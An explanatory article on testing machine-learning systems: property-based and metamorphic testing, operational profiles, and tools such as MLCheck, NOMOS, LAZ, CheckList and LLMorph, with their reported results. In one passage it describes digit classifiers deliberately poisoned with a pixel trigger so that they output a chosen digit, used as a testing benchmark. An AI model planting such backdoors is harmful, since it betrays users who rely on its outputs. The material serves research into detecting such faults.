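# Property-based and operational-environment testing of machine-learning systems

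## Test suites, properties and conditions of use

Testing a machine-learning system means running it on inputs and judging the outputs, ideally before anyone relies on it. The standard test compares a model's answers with the known answers for examples that the developers kept out of training. Property-based testing, which comes from functional programming, checks a general rule that the system must obey by having a program generate many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Operational testing, a term from weapons procurement, measures how the system performs with the people, equipment and procedures it will work with. Developers have reason to want both, because a system can pass every test they wrote and still fail in use.

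### Suites for programs and for learned models

A test suite for an ordinary program is a collection of small checks. For each check, a programmer picks an input and writes down the expected output, and the computer compares that with the program's actual output. A test of a sorting function might feed it the list [3, 1, 2] and expect [1, 2, 3]. Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019), written by the creator of the Python testing library Hypothesis, calls this example-based testing because each test fixes one concrete scenario.

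Programmers often judge how thorough a test suite is by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines or branches that run during the tests. Low coverage is a useful warning, because no test can find a fault in code that never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite is thorough, since a line can run many times without receiving the input that makes it fail. For a neural network, code coverage is nearly uninformative. The same few matrix multiplications run for every image, so a single photograph can cover most of the code, but whether the network's answer is right depends on its learned parameters.

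Developers of learned models measure accuracy on data. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2018) describes the usual division of that data into three sets. The training set fits the model's parameters, the validation set helps developers choose settings such as the number of layers, and the held-out test set gives the final score. The method assumes that all three are representative samples of the problem. But developers usually draw all three from one collection, so any oddity in the collection, such as its reliance on one hospital's scanner or one city's streets, appears in all three and cannot be detected from the score.

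A good score does not show that the training code is free of bugs either. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2022) focuses on bugs that let training finish but produce a worse model than it should. Because nobody knows in advance what accuracy a bug-free program would reach, the accuracy alone does not reveal these bugs. The paper also cites work by D'Amour and colleagues on models with equally strong held-out scores that behaved very differently once deployed.

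In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) studied what projects test in practice. They took the 500 most popular of 29,972 GitHub repositories and filtered these down to eleven working systems with tests in Python or C++, including the driving platform Apollo, the speech recogniser DeepSpeech and the drug-discovery library DeepChem. Six people then labelled a random sample of 1,588 test cases by hand.

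Most of the tests would look familiar to any programmer. About a quarter gave the code invalid input and checked that it raised an error. About 17% compared a number with an expected value and allowed a small tolerance, because randomness and floating-point arithmetic make results differ slightly between runs. Averaged over the kinds of test, 20% concerned model training and 16% the preparation of input variables, compared with 4% for deployment and 6% for monitoring afterwards. Only 11% of the projects had end-to-end tests of the whole system. One of these tests created a random dataset, trained a network on it and checked that the network classified it correctly, which will catch faults in how the components connect but very little else.

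Openja and colleagues also sorted the tests by "property", which they use loosely to mean any quality a system should have, such as speed or privacy. Nearly all the projects tested correctness, consistency and efficiency. Five tested security or privacy. Tests of bias and fairness made up 6% of the total in recommendation systems and less elsewhere, and these figures are probably too high because the team included checks for overfitting (a model memorising its training data). Eleven public projects are a small sample, and companies may well test deployed models in ways that leave no file in a repository. But these projects are popular and mature, and their tests mostly check that the code runs as written.

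### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. In a held-out test set, the oracle is the label, which a person usually had to supply. Inputs outside that set have no label. A program can generate a million new street scenes overnight, but someone would still have to label each one. This is called the oracle problem, and it predates modern machine learning. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, whose correct output nobody knows or could work out with reasonable effort.

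Learned models have no test oracle for either their answers to new inputs or their learned parameters, so a mistake in the mathematics of the training code can go unnoticed indefinitely. Even when someone notices a wrong answer, such as a misread image, it may be a symptom of a bug or just part of the model's expected error rate.

Testers can partly work around not knowing the right answer in two ways. One is to compare two programs that should give the same output. Nupic, a platform in the sample of Openja and colleagues, has the same algorithm in both Python and C++, and its tests feed random data to the two versions and compare the results. If the results differ, at least one version is wrong, but matching results don't rule out a shared mistake. The other way is to check only that the output obeys a rule.

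### Property-based testing

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) is a tool for testing programs in the functional language Haskell. The programmer writes a property, which is a statement that must hold for every valid input, and a generator, which is a program that produces random inputs. QuickCheck tests the property on 100 of these inputs by default. If the property fails on one, QuickCheck prints that input as a counterexample.

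Reversing two joined lists should give the reverse of the second list followed by the reverse of the first. A programmer can test a list-reversing function against this property without writing out the expected result for any particular list. Claessen and Hughes give an example in which the property is misstated, with the two reversed lists left in their original order. After one test, QuickCheck returned the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample. The function was right and the property was wrong. A counterexample shows only that the function and the property conflict, so a person has to decide which to correct.

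The faults a property test can find depend on how its inputs are generated. Another property from Claessen and Hughes states that inserting an element in its proper place in an ordered list leaves the list ordered. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded those out of order, and the property passed 100 tests. But in one run 43% of the remaining lists were empty, and in another only 19 of the 100 had more than one element, because a short list is much more likely to be in order by chance. The tests therefore had few chances to reveal a fault that affects only longer lists. Claessen and Hughes recommend a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

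Generating varied, valid test inputs remains difficult. Tjoa, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Random Generators*, point out that the list generator a programmer would naturally write, which chooses evenly between stopping and adding an element, returns the empty list half the time. Their system automatically adjusts the probabilities of such choices to make inputs more varied and more often valid. On benchmark programs, the tuned generators found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. A report that a program passed 100 tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were tested.

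Random counterexamples also tend to contain a lot that is irrelevant to the fault. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows one for a faulty search tree (a branching structure that keeps its entries in order) that has 31 nodes, only one of which matters to the fault. Testing tools reduce such inputs by shrinking. The tool tries smaller variants of the failing input, keeps the first that still fails, and repeats from there until none of the smaller variants fails. The result need not be the smallest possible counterexample, because the search can stop at an input where every small step removes the failure.

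In QuickCheck, the programmer writes the shrinking step separately from the generator, and shrinking can turn a valid tree into an invalid one. Hypothesis instead simplifies the random choices that produced the failing input and reruns the generator on them, so every simplified input still follows the generator's rules. *Compositional Generator Equivalence (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that this method works well without any effort from the user but gives the user no way to steer the shrinking. It is unclear whether tying shrinking to the generator is better overall. Keles and colleagues compared three Haskell tools, not including Hypothesis, and found that QuickCheck's older approach was usually faster and about as good at reaching small counterexamples.

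Another advantage of generated inputs is that nobody can fit the code to them, because the samples are created only when the test runs (*Hypothesis-awkward*, 2026). This matters for any system that developers tune against its tests, since a fixed test set offers no such protection once people have seen it.

### Metamorphic relations

Some properties concern one output on its own: a sorted list must be in order. Others connect several runs. A metamorphic relation, an idea that T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, is a property of the second kind. For a function f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ it has the form

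if R(x₁, …, xₙ), then S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where R is a relation among the inputs and S a relation among the outputs. S may also refer to the inputs. For the sine function, let R be x₂ = π − x₁ and let S be f(x₁) = f(x₂). A tester can check this for any angle without knowing a single sine. The law for reversing joined lists has the same form with three inputs: the two lists and their combination.

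For a learned model, R usually describes a change to the input that should not affect the output, or should affect it in a known direction. For example, rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, and a tester can check this without a label for either version. Testers of language models have built families of tests on such relations.

A metamorphic relation can hold even when every output is wrong. A function that always returns zero passes the sine test, and a model that rejects every applicant treats reworded applications alike. The relation is also only as good as R. If a rewording assumed to be harmless changes the meaning, the model may be right to change its answer, in which case the tester records a false failure.

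When QuickCheck finds a list that a function reverses wrongly, the function has a bug and the programmer fixes it. But testers expect a model to misinterpret some sentences, so it is more useful to know how often such failures occur in use. Tests on generated inputs cannot measure that rate, because the generator produces inputs in whatever proportions its author chose.

### How often a system fails in use

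Claessen and Hughes wrote in 2000 that random testing works best when the test data follow the distribution of real data, but that the author of a reusable function cannot know how others will use it. The developer of a complete system can at least try to find out how it will be used. In 1993, John Musa, a software-reliability engineer, named the distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. It assigns to each kind of input the probability that it will occur.

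With a profile p(x), the probability that the system fails on an input in use is

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · F(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. (If the system behaves randomly, F(x) is its probability of failing on x.) A tester can change the answer without touching the system at all, simply by changing p.

Suppose that a model is right on 98% of easy inputs and 70% of hard ones. On a test set with 10% hard inputs, its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%. In use, half the inputs are hard, and accuracy falls to 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 70% = 84%. The error rate more than triples, from 4.8% to 16%, although the model's accuracy on each kind of input hasn't changed. If the developers had reported the two accuracies separately, anyone who knew the mix in use could have predicted the 84%. Some sampling methods for estimating accuracy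 from a small number of labels use the same reweighting.

This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system met in training or testing and the data it meets in use. Write x for the input and y for the correct answer. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input does not. A handwriting reader built on forms that adults filled in goes to work in a primary school.
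- Label shift: the mix of answers changes, while the inputs that go with each answer look as they did. In January more of a clinic's patients have influenza than in July, but a patient with influenza has the same symptoms.
- Concept shift: the right answer for the same input changes. A house of a given size in a given street sells for less after interest rates rise.

Label shift can make a test's positive results much less reliable even when its accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a test detects 90% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, half of those it flags are sick. If 1% are sick, only about 8% of those it flags are sick. Concept shift is harder to guard against before release because it makes the old labels wrong.

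A test run with no failures puts an upper bound on a system's failure probability, at a chosen confidence level. Suppose that testers draw n inputs independently from the operational profile and the system handles every one correctly. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). Once np reaches 3, this chance is below 5%, because e^(−3) is about 0.0498. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, showing that p is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

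This bound holds only if the tests are independent and the oracle catches every failure. A thousand frames from one car journey amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. If the developers fix a failure and run the same inputs again, those inputs are no longer fresh draws. The bound also applies only to the profile that supplied the inputs. If 300 tests without a failure include 30 hard inputs, those 30 show only that the failure rate on hard inputs is below roughly 10%. If the system is then used where half of the inputs are hard, its overall failure rate could be about 5%, five times the bound from the 300 tests.

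### Testing in the operational environment

Even a perfect sample of inputs leaves out the people who supply them and act on the results. The operational environment includes these users, as well as the equipment, data sources, procedures and other systems around the system under test. United States law has long required tests at this level for major weapons. Title 10 of the US Code defines operational test and evaluation as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether a weapon or other equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The definition also suits systems used in a clinic or on a road, with those settings in place of combat. A held-out test set does not meet its two requirements, realistic conditions and typical users, because the inputs are already collected and cleaned and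 nobody has to do anything with the output.

A test suite can therefore miss a failure for several different reasons, and adding more tests of the same kind may not help with any of them. The property may never have been stated, as when a lender tracks accuracy for years without checking whether two applicants who differ only in sex get the same decision. The property may be stated but the relevant inputs missing, as when every road image shows dry weather. The inputs may all be present but in the wrong proportions, like the hard cases that made up a tenth of the test set and half of the work. The suite may leave out the operating environment. An image classifier can do very well on sharp photographs and be of little use in a clinic whose staff lack the time and light to take them. Finally, the suite may measure the wrong kind of success. A hospital alarm can get an excellent score for correctly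 identifying sick patients even if it does so an hour after their doctors have started treating them.

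## Loan decisions and other models tested against stated rules

Suppose a bank uses a learned model to decide loan applications. If the model denies someone a loan and the same person applies again with a lower income and nothing else changed, the model should deny the loan again. This rule is a metamorphic relation, so a tester can check it without knowing who deserves a loan.

Scoring a model on a labelled test set cannot reveal a violation, because a violation involves the same applicant at two incomes and the test set records each applicant with one income and one outcome. Even if two applicants happened to differ only in income, the scoring would compare each decision with its own label, not with the other decision. Test accuracy therefore does not show whether a model obeys the rule, and even a perfectly accurate model can break it.

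Write M(x) for the model's decision on applicant x. The rule is:

if y has a lower income than x, x and y agree on every other feature, and M(x) = deny, then M(y) = deny.

The loan rule is an example of monotonicity, which means that raising one input never pushes the output in the wrong direction. It is a 2-safety property because exposing a violation takes two runs of the model. In general, a k-safety property can be refuted with k runs. "Deny a loan to anyone with no income" is a 1-safety property, while most metamorphic relations are k-safety properties with k of two or more. Individual fairness is also a 2-safety property. It requires a model M to give M(x) = M(y) whenever x and y differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex.

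### A counterexample by hand

Take an invented model that scores applicants on income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in their current job:

score = income + 2 × years − debt, plus 25 if income is below 20.

The bank grants a loan at 40 points or more. A model could easily learn the 25 extra points, even though they look absurd. Perhaps most past applicants with incomes under €20,000 were students whose parents had guaranteed the loan, and the bank's records don't list guarantors. These applicants repaid, so the extra points would raise the model's accuracy on any test set from the same records.

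A property-based tester generates applicants at random and lowers each one's income by a random amount.

| Income | Years | Debt | Decision | Lower income | New decision | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 3 | 4 | grant (54) | 30 | deny (32) | holds |
| 34 | 2 | 10 | deny (28) | 27 | deny (21) | holds |
| 31 | 6 | 7 | deny (36) | 17 | grant (47) | broken |

The third test gives a counterexample, which the tool then shrinks. Setting the debt to 0 raises the first score to 43, so the model grants the loan and the violation disappears. Setting the years to 0 instead gives scores of 24 and 35, both denials. Setting the years to 3 preserves the violation, with scores of 30 and 41. The tool can then reduce the debt to 0 (37 and 48), followed by the years (31 and 42), and it lowers the two incomes together until they reach 20 and 19. In the final pair, the model denies a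 loan to someone earning €20,000 but grants it to the same person earning €19,000. Neither case involves debt or job history, so a developer can focus on how the model handles income.

Random testing succeeds quickly here because many income cuts cross the €20,000 line. If the extra points applied only to incomes between €19,000 and €19,200, few random cuts would land in that range.

### MLCheck

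Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCHECK*, used a solver to direct the search. The user of their tool writes the property in Python with two functions: Assume, for conditions on the inputs, and Assert, for the condition on the outputs. For the loan rule, the user would assume that x and y agree on everything except income, where y's is lower, and assert that a denial for x implies a denial for y. The user doesn't have to write a generator. MLCheck needs only the model's answers and no access to its parameters, and it works as follows:

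1. It generates random applicants, gets the model's decision on each, and trains a simpler stand-in model on those decisions. The stand-in is either a decision tree or a small neural network, by default with two hidden layers of ten neurons.
2. It translates the stand-in into logical constraints. For a tree, these are the conditions along each path to a decision. For a network, they are the arithmetic of each neuron. Because the property involves two applicants, MLCheck writes out the stand-in twice.
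3. It adds the user's assumptions and the opposite of the assertion, and passes everything to Z3. This is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Any solution is a pair of applicants for whom the stand-in breaks the rule.
4. It runs that pair through the real model. If the real model breaks the rule too, MLCheck keeps the pair as a test case, excludes it from the constraints and asks the solver for another.
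5. If the real model obeys the rule, the stand-in was wrong about at least one of the two applicants. MLCheck adds the real decisions to the stand-in's training data and, after several such false alarms, retrains it.

On the invented model, a tree might at first place the cutoff for the extra points at €22,000. The solver could then propose two applicants with incomes of €30,000 and €21,000 and no debt or job history. The real model denies both, so MLCheck corrects the tree, and a later pair, such as €30,000 and €19,000, does violate the rule. MLCheck reports only counterexamples that the real model confirms. But if the solver finds none, this shows only that the tree obeys the rule. For example, if the first random sample contained nobody with an income under €20,000, the tree would not include the extra points, and the solver would miss the violation.

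Sharma and colleagues' credit experiments tested individual fairness with respect to gender, not the income rule. They trained six kinds of classifier on each of two datasets, Adult (32,561 census records) and German Credit (1,000 borrowers), and compared MLCheck with SG and AEQUITAS, two tools built specifically to find this kind of discrimination. Counting the better result from its two stand-ins, MLCheck found the most unfair pairs for ten of the twelve models, including two that the other tools could not run on. For logistic regression on German Credit it found 145 pairs on average, while SG and AEQUITAS each found 63. SG found more pairs than MLCheck on a decision tree for Adult (225 to 214, which is within the noise) and on a random forest for German Credit (251 to 155), though the paper's text mentions only one of these two results. MLCheck also found unfair pairs in models from both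 training methods designed to prevent discrimination.

The other experiments used the Python library Hypothesis as a baseline. In 36 tests of whether classifiers respected relations such as "every actor is a person", MLCheck and Hypothesis both found violations in 12, only MLCheck found them in five, and neither did in 19.

The last models tested were digit classifiers that the team had deliberately poisoned so that they would classify any image with certain pixels set as a 4 or a 5. A counterexample was an image with those pixels set that the model did not classify as the intended digit. Hypothesis stopped after about 40 minutes with an error that it could not satisfy the assumptions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the 100 input features. But the error suggests that Hypothesis was generating random images and discarding those without the required pixels, much as QuickCheck discarded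 unordered lists. A generator that set those pixels directly would have been a stronger baseline.

MLCheck's design limits it to fairly small inputs, since images with thousands of pixels would overwhelm the solver. It also cannot test statistical properties, such as equal approval rates for two groups. Sharma, Melnikov and colleagues later extended MLCheck to models that output numbers (*Property-Driven Black-Box Testing of Numeric Functions*, 2023). They tested four learned functions against eleven properties and found 30 violations, while Hypothesis found 22. All four functions violated monotonicity.

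### NOMOS

The loan rule itself comes from Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. They presented NOMOS, a language for writing k-safety properties of any kind of model. In NOMOS the rule could look like this, if income is feature 3 and the model returns 0 for a denial:

```
input a;
var income := getFeat(a, 3);
var lower := income - randInt(1, 20);
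var b := setFeat(a, 3, lower);
requires 0 <= lower;
output first;
output second;
{
  first = predict(a)
  second = predict(b)
}
ensures first == 0 ==> second == 0;
```

The `requires` line restricts the inputs, the code between braces calls the model, and the `ensures` line states what must hold afterwards. NOMOS turns this into a test harness, a Python program that runs the tests. The harness picks a random applicant from the test set, makes the change, discards the pair if it violates a `requires` line, calls the model and checks the result. It repeats this until it has run a set number of valid tests. NOMOS uses no solver or stand-in, so it can handle images and sound as easily as tables.

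Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets. Two datasets were tables: German Credit and COMPAS, which concerns criminal defendants and their risk of reoffending. The others covered handwritten digits, spoken commands, hotel reviews and two simulated control tasks. One property required that a model which reads a blurred digit correctly also read the sharp original correctly. Another concerned LunarLander, a game in which a learned policy lands a spacecraft. The policy should win at least as often when it starts higher, because it has more time. The engines behave randomly, so each test plays ten games from each of two starting heights. This is called a 20-safety property because checking it takes 20 runs.

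NOMOS ran 5,000 tests per property and found violations of 26 of the 32 properties. It found only about 16 distinct violations in the digit reader, but more than 750 for each of the four hotel-review rules. Two German Credit models, a neural network with 78% accuracy and a decision tree with 70%, between them broke eight of the ten credit rules, none of which was about income. In about 75 distinct cases, the tree rated an applicant less favourably for requesting a smaller loan. In about 48, the network rated an applicant less favourably after a promotion.

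Christakis and colleagues then tried using violations to improve training, but only on LunarLander. Normal training starts each practice game from a random position. Their guided version regularly tested the policy and started more and more games from positions where it had broken a rule. They ran each method ten times and compared the policies with the fewest violations from each run. Guided training gave fewer violations in eight pairs of runs and the same number in two, averaging 10.9 violations against 16.7 for normal training. Among the highest-scoring policies, guided training gave a better score in nine pairs and fewer violations in seven. These results are encouraging, but the guided policies had practised on the same kind of violation that the tests counted. The results also provide little evidence about whether a bank could repair a loan model this way without losing accuracy.

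In *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, Enişer (2025) later extended the NOMOS language to models that translate code between programming languages, and tested several of them against 38 properties. One property is that renaming a parameter in the original function should not change the number of parameters in the translation.

### Fewer calls to the model

NOMOS spends most of its running time on calls to the model, and each call to a commercial model may cost money. Many of these calls are unnecessary. For example, if the model grants the first loan in the specification above, the rule holds whatever the model's output for the lower income, so the tester can skip the second call.

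*Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) introduces LAZ, which automatically skips model calls that can't change a test's result. Before each call, LAZ calculates the range of values each output could still take. If the property would hold throughout these ranges, or fail throughout them, LAZ skips the remaining calls. Suppose that after 15 of the 20 LunarLander games, the policy has won six from the harder start and two from the easier one. Only three games from the easier start remain, so the policy can win at most five from there, fewer than the six it has already won from the harder start. The test has already failed, so LAZ skips the last five games.

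The order of the calls also affects how long testing takes. If the bank grants 70% of applications, checking the higher income first settles 70% of the tests in one call, while checking the lower income first settles only those in which the model denies the loan at that income. LAZ tries each order on a small share of the tests, 10% in total by default, and uses the fastest for the rest.

On the 32 NOMOS properties, Isychev and colleagues' LAZ found the same number of violations as NOMOS and ran a median of 33% more tests per second. The largest gain was 60%, and on one property LAZ was 2% slower. It skipped 34% of model calls for German Credit and 47% for the digit reader, the latter close to the 50% limit for a test that needs at least one of its two calls. For BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, it skipped only 4%.

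Arif and Hartung's (2026) tool, TestifAI, cuts calls by 60–80% by testing image and language classifiers on one or two changes and predicting how they will respond to three or four at once. The error in its overall robustness estimate is below 7%. TestifAI saves more calls than LAZ, but it replaces some tests with predictions, while LAZ leaves every test result unchanged.

### Judging rules and counterexamples

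None of these tools can determine whether a rule is right. Christakis and colleagues leave that to the user, and even the loan rule has exceptions. If a government guarantees loans to people earning under €20,000, a bank may reasonably lend to someone earning €19,000 and refuse the same person at €20,000. Instead of asking a user for rules, Durelli, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *Property-based Testing for Machine Learning Models*, fit a decision tree to the training data and turn its branches into properties. But these properties can repeat any pattern in the data, right or wrong, so on the invented bank's records the method could turn the 25 extra points into a rule that the model must follow.

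The tests may also generate applicants who could not exist. For example, a test may lower an applicant's income and change nothing else, but if the records also contain the loan instalment as a percentage of disposable income, that percentage has to rise. MLCheck can keep each feature within the range found in the training data, but Sharma and colleagues switched this option off in their experiments. NOMOS starts from real people in the test set, which reduces this problem, but its COMPAS tests then added as many as ten felonies to a person's record. A violation on an impossible applicant can still expose faulty logic in the model, but it does no direct harm to anyone.

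The number of violations depends heavily on how the tool generates inputs. In the COMPAS experiments, one rule stated that risk must not fall when a person's offences rise, and another that risk must not rise when they fall. These are the same rule read in opposite directions, and any pair of people that breaks one breaks the other. Yet the average counts for the neural network were very different:

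| Feature changed | Violations when it rises | Violations when it falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0.0 |
| Misdemeanours | 619.7 | 4.0 |
| Other offences | 289.0 | 3.0 |

This is probably because few people in the test set have long records. Tests that add offences move into a region where the network performs badly, while tests that remove offences seldom start there. These counts don't measure harm in use, which depends on how often such people appear in practice and how much a wrong decision harms them. A violation also doesn't show which of the two decisions was wrong.

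Finding no violations, as with the zero in the table, can also prove little. Six of the 32 rules produced no violations. For four of them, Christakis and colleagues found that the models barely used the relevant feature, so changing it had almost no effect. They suggest that the training data were enough to make the other two hold. But those two, on felonies and on violent reoffending, are reversals of rules that the same models broke, so the results already contained counterexamples to both. MLCheck's stand-ins can also hide violations. On the digit classifiers with the most poisoned training images, the decision-tree stand-in found no counterexamples in 20 runs per model, while the network stand-in found one in every run.

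## Language models tested by rewording their inputs

Even a close synonym can change the meaning of a sentence, so when a language model gives a different answer to a reworded input, the difference is not always an error. By contrast, a tester who lowers a loan applicant's income by €1,000 knows exactly what has changed.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for deciding what to test in a language system and generating the tests. The tester fills in a table. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, recognising synonyms or coping with typos. The columns are three types of test. For a system that judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, they work like this:

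- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers. A template combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which the system should call negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should leave its sentiment as it was.
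- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer one way or not at all. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

The invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Minimum functionality tests need labels, but one label covers every sentence a template produces.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. Some of the failure rates were:

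| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Change a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

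Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, and these rates do not measure how often the models fail in use. But the results do show that a model with a high average score can still fail most tests of a particular kind. BERT was right on 91.5% of the validation sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end.

CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. Microsoft's sentiment team, which had its own benchmark for negation, spent about five hours using CheckList. The team thought of about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about, though Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many.

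They also ran a controlled study in which 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six people worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 bugs each that they considered worth fixing. Six given the list of capabilities found an average of 5.5, and six given both the list and the template tool found 6.2. People with the template tool wrote 198 examples per test instead of 5 but found few additional bugs, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the list. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study provides no evidence about the two metamorphic types.

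### LLMorph and its catalogue of relations

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected the metamorphic relations that other researchers had used. They searched 1,024 papers, kept 44 and extracted 191 relations for 24 tasks, including translation, summarising and plagiarism detection. They left out papers that tested only for bias. In most of the relations, the output should stay the same after a change to the input such as a typo, a synonym or an irrelevant extra sentence. In others, the output should change, for instance after the keywords are removed.

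The team then built LLMorph, which runs 36 of these relations. According to Cho and colleagues, an earlier tool, METAL, had 13 relations, and its creators did not check how many of the violations it reported were false alarms.

LLMorph changes a text from a dataset, gives both versions to the model with the same instructions and compares the two answers. It uses ordinary code for simple changes, such as typos, and a language model, Hermes 2, for harder ones, such as paraphrases. When the answers are free text, a smaller language model scores their similarity, and LLMorph compares the score with a fixed threshold.

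Cho and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The premise was about a man playing, and the hypothesis was that he was performing. GPT-4 first answered "neutral", but after a paraphrase it answered that the hypothesis follows. LLMorph reported a violation, and a person can see that "neutral" was right, because the man might have been playing at home.

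The experiments covered GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: inference, sentiment, answering questions about a passage, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. In about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. The differences between relations were much larger:

| Change | Expected result | Violations |
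| --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two entities whose relation runs one way, such as parent and child | The opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | A different answer | 39% |
| Replace characters with random ones | The same answer | 23% |
| Paraphrase the text | The same answer | 17% |
| Change nothing | The same answer | 10% |
| Compare two hypotheses that follow from one premise | No contradiction | Under 1% |

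The 10% violation rate for unchanged inputs suggests that over half of the paraphrase violations might have occurred without any paraphrase, because the models' answers vary from run to run. This comparison is rough, since the two averages weight the four tasks differently. Changing the capitalisation also gave 10%, so that result is little evidence that capital letters confuse these models.

Cho and colleagues reran every failed test nine more times. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, including 28% that failed in all ten. The team concluded that randomness was not a major concern, but the other 38% failed in five or fewer. A tester who sees one violation should repeat both versions several times before concluding that the rewording caused it.

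### Comparison with labelled tests

The four datasets had labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether each original answer was right:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The 11% are the cases that labelled testing missed. Cho and colleagues' introduction describes them as 11% of failures, but the table shows that they are 11% of all tests (the four figures add up to 101% because of rounding). These cases make up about half of the violations. In each, the model answered the original correctly, so any real error must be in its answer to the changed version.

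A tester with labels could also have caught many of these errors. If a rewording preserves the right answer, the original's label also fits the new version, so the tester can score both. Metamorphic tests are therefore most useful when there are no labels. Even then they miss many errors. The original answer was wrong in 37 of every 100 cases, and the relation still held in 27 of those 37, because a model that misunderstands a text often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way.

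### How many violations are real

Cho and colleagues judged by hand three violations from each combination of model, task and relation. They give the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another, and the share that were real faults as about 60% or 62%.

Suppose 60% of violations are real faults. If 18% of 1,000 tests produce violations, 108 of those 180 violations are real faults and 72 are false alarms. The confirmed fault rate is therefore 10.8%, and someone who investigates every violation checks two false alarms for every three faults found.

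This calculation assumes that the 60% from the sample holds for violations in general. It may not, because the sample gave every relation equal weight, however many violations it produced. For example, one relation might produce 300 violations, 40% of them real, and another might produce 20, 80% of them real. An equal sample from each would suggest that 60% are real, but the true share is 136 out of 320, or 42.5%. The sample could also underestimate the share, since Cho and colleagues report that the relation with an 80% violation rate, in which LLMorph swaps two entities, had few false alarms.

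The calculation also assumes that the people judging the violations were right. Even then, 10.8% is not the models' error rate in use.

False alarms matter less to a tester who only wants to know whether a system has got worse. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends choosing five to ten relations that suit the system, running them whenever the model or its instructions change, and watching the violation rate. But false alarms can make a change look smaller than it is. If they stay at 7.2% of tests while the violation rate falls from 18% to 12%, real faults fall from 10.8% to 4.8% of tests, a drop of more than half, although violations fall by only a third. The false-alarm rate may also change, since a new model may phrase its answers in ways the comparison handles badly.

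### Why false alarms arise

The most common cause of false alarms in the LLMorph study was a change to the input that was too large or too small. In one test, LLMorph misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile and still required the same answer. In sentiment analysis, replacing "great" with "superb" can legitimately raise the score, although the same kind of substitution may not affect the answer to a question about a building's height.

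A comparison of outputs can also be too strict. A model asked about the relation between Charles I and Charles II might answer "son" once and "successor" the next time, which are both correct but differ in meaning. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because LLMorph treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different answers.

Rerunning a test does not reliably separate false alarms from real faults. In the LLMorph reruns, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. False alarms caused by a bad input were the most persistent, with 46% failing every time, because each rerun used the same altered text.

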